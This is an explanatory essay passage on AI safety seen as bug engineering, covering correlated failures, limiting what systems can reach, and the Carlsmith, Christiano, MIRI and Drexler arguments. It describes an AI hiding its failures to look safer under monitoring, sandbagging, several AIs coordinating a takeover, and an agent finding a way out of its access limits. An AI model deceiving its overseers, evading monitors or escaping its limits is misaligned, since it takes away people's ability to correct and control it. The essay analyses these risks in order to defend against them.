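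In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not download the correction, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Copies of a self-modifying system may become different as they learn from different users, so some faults would affect fewer copies, but the copies usually start from the same weights and often receive the same later updates.

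Carlsmith applies similar reasoning to AI takeover. Even if no single AI could take over the world, several might do so by coordinating, or by seeking power at about the same time. A war could prompt many systems to try at once, or one system's attempt could encourage the others. If the attempts are months apart, people have time to deal with the first before the second begins. Carlsmith thinks preventing any single AI from becoming powerful enough to take over is plausible and worth working towards. Preventing a group from taking over is harder, because the AIs that keep one system in check could themselves join it.

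### Failures that hide themselves

A fault can also delay its own discovery by making its failures hard to recognise. If people recognise one failure in ten, they will find the fault after about ten failures on average. If they recognise one in 10,000, they will need about 10,000. Heartbleed had this effect without any intelligence behind it. A capable AI might conceal failures deliberately, and MIRI warns that an AI could change its outward behaviour to look safer than it is. Monitoring would then show fewer problems as the danger increased.

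Christiano replies that researchers can study deception before it becomes dangerous. If they learn to detect it, they can see the other problems and work on them in the usual way. This is a good reason to work on deception first, but progress so far is limited, as the auditors' poor results in the sandbagging contest showed.

### Every bug and every catastrophic bug

Yampolskiy asks for software without any bugs, while Yudkowsky, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, would settle for a powerful, useful AI with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. To meet Yudkowsky's lower standard, developers only need to deal with catastrophic bugs, the critical bugs that could do so much damage that society could not recover. OpenAI, for example, could have left its models' habit of mentioning goblins unfixed without endangering anyone.

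Developers often can't tell which unknown bugs are catastrophic. But how bad a bug is depends partly on what the system can do, so engineers can make many bugs harmless without finding them if they limit what the system can do. The drone's monitor and backup do this for bugs in its learning controller.

Eric Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute applies this idea to very capable AI, and gives language translation as an example of a service that could be superintelligent and still safe. A translation program could have critical bugs, since mistranslating a dose could kill a patient. Catastrophic bugs would be much less likely if the program could only translate and people checked important translations.

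MIRI objects that a limited AI may be as safe as a sponge, but having one doesn't stop another company from building a dangerous AI. On this view, a safe AI must also be powerful enough to prevent others from building unsafe ones, and an AI with that much power can't be harmless. Christiano disputes that any single decisive act is necessary. He argues that safe systems could help with research, demonstrate the dangers convincingly, and use up opportunities that a dangerous AI would otherwise exploit. MIRI's objection about competition is serious, because somebody has to make careless developers adopt limits too, but it doesn't show that limits fail on the systems that have them.

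MIRI's other objection is that abilities generalise, so nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Engineers can, however, give the system only the keys to the red car. This limits its access rather than its ability, so safety depends on whether the system can get other keys. OpenAI's agent found a way out in September, and a more capable agent would presumably find routes harder to foresee.

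People can therefore guard against every catastrophic bug without finding all bugs, if they can list the ways a system could do catastrophic damage and block each one with a mechanism simple enough to verify. This is realistic for a drug pump or a drone. For a general agent that writes code and uses the internet, nobody has a complete list, and the agent's updates can create new ways to do damage. People must also make sure that no update accidentally breaks the blocking mechanism. A mistake of this kind in an update cut off contact with Viking 1.
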